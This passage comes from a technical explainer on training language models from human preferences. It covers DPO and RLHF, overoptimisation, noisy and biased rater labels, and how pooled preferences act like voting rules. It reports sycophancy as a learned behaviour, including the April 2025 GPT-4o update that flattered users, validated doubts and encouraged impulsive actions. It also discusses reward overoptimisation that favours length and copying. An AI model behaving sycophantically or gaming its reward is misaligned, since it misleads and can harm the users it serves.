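RLHF would penalise the second policy. If the reference model produces C once in a million responses and the policy produces it 99.9% of the time, the KL divergence is about 13.8. PPO would detect this as soon as the policy started producing C, but DPO cannot detect it because it never generates C.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) develops this into a general distinction. Methods such as DPO and IPO need comparisons that cover every response any policy under consideration might produce, whereas RLHF with fresh samples needs to cover only those the best policy would produce. The paper constructs a policy that exactly minimises the IPO loss but has an unlimited KL divergence from the reference model.

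*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* objects to a similar counterexample for DPO because it is unclear whether training would arrive at such a policy. Rafailov and colleagues provide some evidence that it can. They built a small artificial task in which a model makes a series of three-way choices. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on a preferred sequence, then trained it on a single comparison using DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related method that stops widening the gap between the two sequences once it exceeds a margin. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data, and the probability of both sequences in the comparison fell.

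This experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how serious it usually is, because a network trained on one comparison has far more freedom than a language model trained on thousands. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) addresses this problem by keeping the DPO loss on the existing comparisons and adding a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy. This requires generating text during training, but it doesn't require new labels.

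### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, and ran the same test on IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

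With all three methods, as with RLHF, the policy's win rate rose and then fell as it moved further from the reference model. When the developer allowed a large KL divergence, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data, and training on the remaining comparisons made the summaries worse.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, $d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall in win rates than for the exact formula.

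IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two methods and stayed closer to the reference model at the same setting, as Azar and colleagues had predicted. IPO showed little or no decline with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The 1-billion-parameter models started to overoptimise almost immediately with every method.

Length explains only part of the overoptimisation. The smaller models' implicit rewards correlated much more strongly with summary length than the larger models' did, which suggests that a weak model learns the simplest pattern in the comparisons. But the policies still overoptimised when the researchers added a correction for length.

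For DPO and SLiC, the usual training statistics, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit rewards, had little relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and the win rate. A developer therefore has to judge the policy's responses themselves at several points during training.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the decline has a different cause than in RLHF. In RLHF, the policy produces unfamiliar responses and the reward model overrates them. In direct methods, many policies achieve the same loss on the comparisons, including some that favour responses unlike any in the data. The experiments used fairly small models and GPT-4's judgements in place of people's, so they are weaker evidence about how soon a large model would start to decline.

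### Iterative DPO

If old comparisons say too little about the policy's new responses, the obvious remedy is to compare the new responses. Iterative DPO does this in rounds. Zhang and colleagues describe a common version:

1. Train a separate preference model on the existing comparisons, in the same way as a reward model.
2. Have the current policy generate several responses to each of a set of prompts.
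3. Use the preference model to pick the best and worst response to each prompt.
4. Train the policy with DPO on these pairs, then return to the second step with new prompts.

People or a stronger language model can also supply the labels. The procedure needs a reward model and has to generate text, which brings back much of what DPO was meant to avoid. But it generates the text in a few large batches and still doesn't need a value function or reinforcement learning.

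Most studies have found that iterative DPO beats offline DPO, as Xu and colleagues did for dialogue. This is unsurprising when the preference model has learned from a larger dataset than the policy. But Zhang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024) and Swamy and colleagues (2025) for the same advantage when both methods start from the same fixed comparisons. That result is harder to explain, because a preference model learned from those comparisons alone can't add any information about people's preferences through its labels.

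The usual explanation is that the policy benefits from training on its own responses, which helps correct its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation, but their experiments suggest that the separate preference model also matters because it becomes better than the policy at judging responses.

### Why a separate judge helps

Any DPO policy can also rank responses by its implicit rewards. Zhang and colleagues compared this implicit reward model with an ordinary, explicit one. Both started from the same Pythia model and trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. The labels came from a larger model, whose preferences counted as ground truth.

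They then gave each judge between 2 and 16 new responses to the same prompt and asked it to identify the best and the worst. The explicit judge was more accurate at every group size. It also predicted the true preference probabilities better on held-out comparisons, but this second result deserves some caution because the paper's formula for the implicit judge leaves out $\beta$. If the experiment did too, the implicit judge's probabilities would be too extreme. The first result would not be affected, because $\beta$ doesn't change which responses the judge ranks best and worst.

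A likely reason is that the explicit judge has fewer ways to fit the data. Its output layer needs one weight for each number in the network's final vector, so a vector of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 weights. The implicit judge uses the layer that predicts the next token, which has about 205 million weights for the same vector and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and it adds up a log ratio for every token in the response. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the implicit judge memorised them, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. Because the explicit judge can't memorise noise, it has to rely on patterns that carry over to new responses.

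This suggests an alternative to iterative DPO that needs less computation because the policy generates no new responses. Zhang and colleagues call it DP3O. They train the explicit judge, use it to estimate the probability that people would prefer each chosen response in the existing data, and train the policy on a mixture of these probabilities and the original labels. Pairs of responses that the judge scores similarly then have less influence than pairs with a clear preference.

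The results below are for a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the chosen responses in the dataset:

| Method | Win rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 41.2 | not given |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 61.8 | not given |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 2.67 |

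DP3O scores 4.7 points below iterative DPO, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the two comparable. DP3O does close about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without any new responses. This is rough evidence that a better judge and fresh responses both contribute. The policy did worse when the researchers used an implicit judge to supply the probabilities instead, which also supports their explanation.

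The experiment favours the explicit reward model, because the true preferences came from a reward model of the same general kind and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Human preferences may be harder for such a network to learn. The theoretical argument also applies only when the explicit and implicit reward models are the same size.

### Errors that carry over between rounds

Iterative DPO depends on the quality of its preference model. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with some of the original labels flipped. With 30% flipped, three rounds of iterative DPO still did better than offline DPO, with a win rate of 54.4% against 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the labels contained almost no information. Offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6%, while iterative DPO's dropped in every round and ended at 11.3%. The preference model had learned to pick the wrong responses, and each round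 trained the policy on more of them.

Errors can also build up through the reference model. In many versions of iterative DPO, the policy from one round becomes the reference model for the next. The loss then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. Clipping in PPO has a similar limitation when used without the KL penalty.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this version on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In each round, a separate reward model labelled new responses, and the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. These are the policy's win rates against the SFT model:

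| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |

Each round helped when the labels were clean, but when just 10% of them were flipped, the third round undid part of the gain. The decline was steeper on prompts from a different dataset, from 57.4 to 51.1.

To remedy this, Fu and Xue build each new reference model from a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the win rate after the third round from 59.7 to 68.4. It helped less when more labels were flipped, and made little difference when half were. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, judged these comparisons, and the researchers tested only one base model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

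## Errors and biases in preference data

Raters make some mistakes at random, but many of their mistakes are biased in the same direction, and some of their disagreements aren't mistakes. Researchers who simulate rater error by flipping labels at random model only the random mistakes. The three problems look alike in a dataset but need different remedies.

Suppose one answer to the earlier question about South Africa's president wrongly names Jacob Zuma, and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking recent sources. A rater who means to pick the correct answer but presses the wrong key makes a random error. If raters who don't know the answer keep picking the wrong one because it sounds more certain without a caveat, the labels have a systematic bias. If both answers instead name Ramaphosa and only one includes the caveat, one rater may find it useful and another may find it tiresome.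 If each would choose the same way next week, their disagreement is stable, and neither is wrong.

### What an agreement rate leaves open

Suppose a share $p$ of raters would pick A over B. Two raters chosen at random agree if both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73%, which is typical for language-model responses, corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.84. An 84/16 split can arise in at least three ways:

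| Cause of the split | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, but 16% of labels are slips | 73% | 73% |
| 84% of people prefer A and 16% prefer B | 73% | 100% |
| B is better, but something about A misleads 84% of raters | 73% | 100% |

Asking the same rater to judge the same pair twice would reveal slips. Telling a bias from a real difference in taste requires evidence from outside the labels, such as a reliable source for the right answer. An average agreement rate of 73% could also come from a mixture of easy and hard pairs, for example if all raters agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest.

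Most datasets don't allow this much analysis. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A single label for A could reflect a unanimous preference, a narrow majority or a slip.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the problem formally. They give each prompt $x$ its own noise scale $q(x)$, so that the Bradley–Terry model becomes

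$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{q(x)}\right)$$

If response A's score is 2 points higher and the noise scale is 2, raters are expected to choose A 73% of the time. The same percentage results from a gap of 1 and a noise scale of 1. Choices alone, however many there are, therefore cannot distinguish a large difference that raters judge carelessly from a small one that they judge well. Ratings of how strongly people prefer a response can help, but Khorasani and colleagues prove that one comparison per prompt is never enough, and many preference datasets have only one. Their method therefore estimates the noise scale with a network that pools information across prompts. They warn that the estimate may also reflect task difficulty or an unclear instruction.

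Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that raters who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores for how strong their preference is. Instead of asking for a score on an absolute scale, they propose showing a rater two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger.

### Measured agreement

The table gives agreement rates from several experiments described earlier. Guessing would give 25% agreement when raters choose among four responses and 50% when they choose between two.

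| Project | Who was compared | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Researchers with each other | about 60 |
| | Researchers with contractors, positive tone | 38 |
| | Researchers with contractors, Reddit summaries | 46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of summaries | Labellers with each other | 72 |
| | Researchers with each other | 73 |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who supplied training data | 72.6 |
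| | Labellers who supplied none | 77.3 |
| Original DPO experiments, pairs of summaries | People comparing DPO with PPO | 65 |
| | People comparing good with poor PPO samples | 87 |

InstructGPT's reward model predicted a labeller's choice almost as accurately as another labeller would have. OpenAI screened the labellers who supplied the training data. A separate group was not screened and supplied no training data, yet its members agreed with one another more often than the screened labellers did.

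How often raters agree depends on the responses they compare as much as on the raters themselves. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement rates of about 65% when their least proficient labellers compared two samples from the same policy, and about 85% when their most proficient labellers compared a rough machine summary with a human one. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike, we should expect agreement to fall even if the raters are as careful as before.

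Some of the disagreement disappears when people discuss the comparisons. Researchers on the summarisation project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. This suggests that many of their differences came from details one of them had missed, but people also give way to each other in discussion, so the figure may overstate how much of the disagreement was error.

Collecting several labels for each comparison also helps. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent mistakes would produce a similar increase. If everyone picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time. But the calculation is the same if the other 17% are people who really prefer the other summary, so a majority vote removes their views as effectively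 as it removes mistakes.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets to find out why raters differ. It sorted the causes into categories, which three of its authors tested by classifying 50 new examples from each dataset. Raters often disagreed about how long an answer should be and how it should be organised. Sometimes the two responses suited users with different backgrounds or goals, and for some creative requests the choice was a matter of taste. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two ways of refusing was better. These are mostly differences in what people want from an assistant, so another round of careful labelling would probably reproduce them.

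### What random errors do

Suppose 80% of people prefer A and a random 10% of labels get flipped. The share of labels for A becomes

$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=0.74$$

The Bradley–Terry gap that fits the data shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip, a preference $p$ becomes

$$p'=0.5+(1-2\varepsilon)(p-0.5)$$

If 10% of labels are flipped, every preference moves a fifth of the way towards 50%. The preferred option stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The difference in score between the two options shrinks most when the preference is strong. For example, a 99% preference becomes 89%, which reduces the difference from 4.6 to 2.1.

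More labels can make up for flipped ones. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the number needed to detect a given preference between two closely matched responses grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 1.6 at 10% and 25 at 40%. Mildly unreliable labels are therefore still worth having. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the data generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out was worse than keeping them. Excluding the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

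A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it during training. In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan change the loss so that the flips cancel out on average. Let $\ell_A$ be the ordinary DPO loss when the record shows a preference for A, and $\ell_B$ the loss when it shows one for B. We want corrected losses $c_A$ and $c_B$ whose averages over the random flips equal the losses for the true labels:

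$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c_A+\varepsilon\,c_B=\ell_A,\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,c_B+\varepsilon\,c_A=\ell_B$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $c_B$ and gives

$$c_A=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_A-\varepsilon\,\ell_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, a label for A counts as 1.125 votes for A and −0.125 votes for B. If 100 raters label the pair above, 74 labels favour A and 26 favour B. The corrected count for A is 1.125 × 74 − 0.125 × 26 = 80, which recovers the true preference.

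The correction works less well when a pair has only one label. A label favouring A then counts as more than one vote for A and a negative vote for B, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards widens. The corrected loss adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, here 0.125, to DPO's usual weight on the pair, so the weight never falls to zero and the pair always pushes the gap wider. Similar pairs with opposite labels have to offset this effect.

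Label smoothing, a more cautious alternative, treats each label as 0.9 votes for the recorded choice and 0.1 for the other response. Training on a pair with one label therefore stops widening the implicit reward gap once it reaches about 2.2. But smoothing also distorts the estimate, which in the example with 100 raters falls from 74% to 69%, further from the true 80%. The 2017 allowance for random answers instead builds the error rate into the predicted preference.

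All of these methods need an error rate, which can't be estimated from a single label per comparison. A wrong guess can erase a real minority preference. If 16% of people really prefer B and the developer assumes that 16% of labels were flipped by mistake, the corrected loss turns an 84/16 split into a unanimous preference for A.

### When the errors share a direction

Random flips weaken the signal, whereas a bias adds a false signal of its own, and collecting more labels only makes the training more certain of it. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, flipping some labels either at random or according to length, so that shorter responses seemed better. The table shows how often each trained model's implicit reward ranked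 held-out pairs correctly, with 50% as the level of guessing:

| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
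| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered DPO's score by one percentage point, while flipping 10% by length lowered it by 11.6 points, leaving it barely better than guessing. The individual figures are rough, since DPO did better with 20% of labels flipped by length than with 10%, and the extra errors can hardly have helped. But the 11.6-point fall is much larger than these irregularities.

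The size of the drop in accuracy may be partly specific to this test, because the held-out labels came from the same kind of raters as the training labels. If those raters tended to favour longer answers, a model that had learned to score shorter ones higher would disagree with the test labels especially often. Some of the lost accuracy would then be due to the raters' bias as well as the model's.

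Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to resist bad labels, gives less weight to pairs that conflict strongly with what the policy has learned. This helps with random flips, which have no pattern for the policy to learn. With biased flips, it performed worse than plain DPO once they reached 20%, and at 40% the model ranked pairs less accurately than chance. The policy probably learned the bias and then gave less weight to the correct labels because they conflicted with it.

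Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, reweights pairs without modelling the errors. For each batch, it shifts the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the chosen responses' average lead over the rejected ones, then gives less weight to pairs whose lead shrinks a lot. GAPO scored highest at nearly every level of both kinds of error, though on biased labels its advantage over DPO had disappeared by the 40% level. It also averages log probabilities over a response's tokens, as SimPO does, which may explain some of its resistance to a length bias.

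GAPO's weights only weakly identify bad labels. In one run with 20% of labels flipped at random, flipped labels made up 30% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 17% of the fifth with the highest, so most of the lowest-weighted pairs were correctly labelled. GAPO also takes about twice as long per training step as SimPO.

Random label flips can harm a model's performance even when ranking accuracy holds up. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 35.7% to 27.8% with GAPO and from 32.1% to 25.1% with SimPO.

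### What raters reward

Length is the best-documented bias in preference data. To limit its effect in their summarisation experiments, Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Differences in length still explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences and the one trained only to imitate. Language models used as judges share this bias. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless the prompt also asked about concision.

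Training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong bias in the policy. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters pick the longer one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.5. Under the KL-regularised objective with $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148. If the reference model produced the two equally often, the trained policy would produce the longer one more than 99% of the time.

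It is harder to say how much of this preference for length is an error. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and Stiennon and colleagues treat balancing coverage against brevity as a judgement any summariser has to make. *Diverging Preferences* notes that RLHF labels often favour long responses overall, but finds that individual raters frequently differ on how much detail they want. Preferring more detail is a matter of taste, while picking the longer answer because it looks more thorough, without reading it closely, is a bias, but both produce the same label.

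Removing length from the calculation can therefore also remove some real preferences, but it often seems to help. Khorasani and colleagues divided each response's implicit reward by its number of tokens, and combined this with their noise scale and with ratings of preference strength. On two sets of prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset with such ratings, the resulting 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat one trained with DPO in 68% and 65% of comparisons, while writing shorter responses on average. A reward model judged the comparisons, and because the method combined three changes, it is difficult to tell how much each one contributed.

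Raters also take shortcuts when a careful check would be slow. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their contractors did this when they preferred copied summaries to human-written ones. The shortcut had some basis, since copied summaries were more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model, the model that copied was accurate on 26 and 29, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But the same workforce also judged the finished model, a kind of evaluation the researchers called "perilous", so they could not tell from its high win rate that the contractors were rewarding copying.

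Annotators can miss errors in a response that sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write responses that varied in assertiveness and asked crowdworkers to mark the mistakes. The crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive responses. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Labelling instructions can have the opposite effect. InstructGPT's labellers were told to reward humility, which is apparently why the model hedged too much.

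People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a response was more likely to win in existing human comparisons if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. The preference for agreement isn't always a fault, because people sometimes agree with an answer because it is right. The comparisons with correct answers are stronger evidence of bias, since whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the raters' opinions.

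### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

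The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, adjustments to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

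Changes to the reward can look harmless individually but together reverse which reply scores higher. Suppose the main reward model scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering reply an extra 0.4 points. The candid reply still leads by 0.6 points with any one of the changes, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

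Thumbs-up data are also more exposed to this bias towards flattery than comparisons by hired labellers. The user giving the thumbs-up is the person being flattered, and has usually seen only one answer. A labeller has less reason to be pleased when the model praises a stranger's business plan.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had the same weakness as the training signal. The automated tests looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. It later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

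## Whose preferences win when raters disagree

Both RLHF and DPO pool everyone's labels and learn a single set of preferences from them. When raters want different things, the outcome depends on who the raters were, how training combines their choices, and how strongly the policy is optimised for the result.

### The people behind the labels

The 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues selected them partly for how well they handled sensitive prompts and partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. The second criterion probably narrowed the range of views, since people who judged responses differently from the researchers were less likely to be hired. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about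 difficult cases. For most of the project, OpenAI used prompts from customers it had picked from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT follows the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly the labellers and themselves, and they don't claim that this was the right group. Even the judges who had supplied no training data were hired through the same companies as the labellers, so their approval of InstructGPT is weak evidence that other people would approve of it.

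For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then talked to models from a set of 21 and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers didn't define a good response. They asked participants to have some conversations about their own values and some about subjects that divide people in their community or country.

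Most people in the survey agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. On average, participants rated the importance of each of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They gave value alignment an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so about two-thirds of the answers fell between 28 and 80. Participants gave these ratings before seeing any responses, so the spread can't come from misreading a response.

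The survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a particular model's response, so they are poor predictors of what someone will pick. Background, including region of birth, somewhat influenced what people chose to discuss, though every topic attracted people from many backgrounds. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English, so it may well understate how much preferences differ around the world.

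### The pooled score is an average win rate

PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, but ordinary reward models take only the prompt and the response as input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but isn't part of that input. The rater's identity is one example, and the rater's task is another. In the public dataset HH-RLHF, people judged helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others.

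Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never find out how they could afford college.

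They prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons like these ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each response wins:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
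|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that wins a majority vote against each rival. But B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C, so the reward model gives B the highest score.

The proof is short. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, a small change to any one score brings no improvement. Setting the derivative for response $y$ to zero gives

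$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)$$

The fitted scores must therefore match each response's average win rate, even if their predictions for individual pairs are wrong. A higher score raises the predicted chance of winning against every opponent, so the response with the highest average win rate must have the highest score.

In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. They predict that 42% of raters prefer A to B and 78% prefer A to C, when the actual figure is 60% for both. The two errors cancel, so A's average is the correct 60%.

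The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the possible ones, and a reward model that can give every response whatever score fits best. No real reward model meets these conditions exactly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI, relaxes the condition on pairs. If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, the score follows a weighted average in which wins against the responses that appear more often count for more. The survey traces the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

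B is not obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority loves and others dislike. Critics object that this rewards blandness. The IPO method described earlier uses the average win rate by design, but most developers who train a Bradley–Terry reward model have not consciously chosen a voting rule.

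The influence of a response like C, which is no one's favourite, is harder to defend. B wins only because C is included. If raters had compared just A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Near-copies can also change the winner, and a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. If the comparisons include four versions of A that raters like equally, each version averages 54% and B averages 52%, so A wins even though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that standard reward training is sensitive to near-copies in this way.

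Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, A's supporters could rank B last, although they prefer it to C. If slightly more than a third of them did this, B's average would drop below 60% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard this as a vulnerability of RLHF. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users whose feedback goes into training might.

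### When RLHF does follow the majority

RLHF is sometimes described as majority rule, which is correct in some cases, such as when there are only two possible responses. Each response's average win rate is then its share of the votes, so the majority's choice gets the higher score.

It is also correct if developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which Halpern and colleagues report is common in prominent systems. The reward model then learns which response won each vote but not the margin. This produces the Copeland ranking, which orders responses by how many of these votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A now comes first.

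*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that when a single person labels each pair, RLHF agrees with pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. A lot of real data seems to be labelled this way. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for instance, had only one labeller because of cost.

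However, when a pair has only one label, that label may not match what most people prefer. Suppose a different, randomly chosen rater labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle with no overall winner. A reward model that reproduces these labels perfectly will therefore often fail to put the population's choice first. In a large dataset, the reward model also generalises across similar pairs labelled by different people, which in effect pools their votes and presumably brings back something like the Borda count.

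### Strong preferences count for little

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how badly this can go wrong. Take an option that is worth 1 to 70% of people and −10 to the other 30%, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The option's average value is

$$0.7\times 1+0.3\times(-10)=-2.3$$

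so on average people would be much better off without it.

If each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the mild supporters pick the option 73% of the time and the strong opponents almost never do. The option wins 0.7 × 73%, or about 51%, of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it slightly higher than the alternative. If the opponents valued it at −1,000 instead of −10, the labels would be practically the same.

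The vote is close only because the mild supporters sometimes choose the other option. If they always chose the option they slightly preferred, it would win 70% of comparisons. Inconsistent choices therefore give some information about how strongly people feel, and raters who choose more consistently reveal less of it.

Better statistics can't recover the missing information from these labels. A nearly indifferent population, in which everyone valued the option at about 0.05, would also choose it 51% of the time, so its comparisons would look identical to those from a population with a large minority that would be badly hurt. More generally, Halpern and colleagues state that pooled comparisons can't reliably identify the response with the highest average value unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage, which isn't the case with the logistic function.

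Aouad and colleagues also derive how much weight each person gets when the value of a response is a weighted sum of its features and the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. A person's weight is the average of $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ over the pairs, where $z$ is the gap in value for that person. This is close to zero for anyone who feels strongly about most pairs. Their conclusion that the people who care most are ignored in the limit seems too strong. In their setting, a person's weight is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of their preferences, so their total influence levels off instead of vanishing. Someone whose typical gap is 10 has about twice the influence of someone whose typical gap is 1, whereas a true average would give them ten times as much.

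All of this assumes that one person's −10 can be compared with another person's 1. Anyone who rejects such comparisons may think each person's vote should count equally. Even those who accept them may not want the highest average. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

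### How the policy amplifies a majority

The reward model's scores still reflect how divided people are. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted scores of A and B differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. The second stage of training turns this narrow lead into a very large one.

This is the same effect that turned a slight preference for longer answers into a near-certainty. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the best policy satisfies

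$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 10. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5, and $1.5^{10}$ is about 58. If the reference model produced the two responses equally often, the trained policy produces A about 98% of the time and B about 2%.

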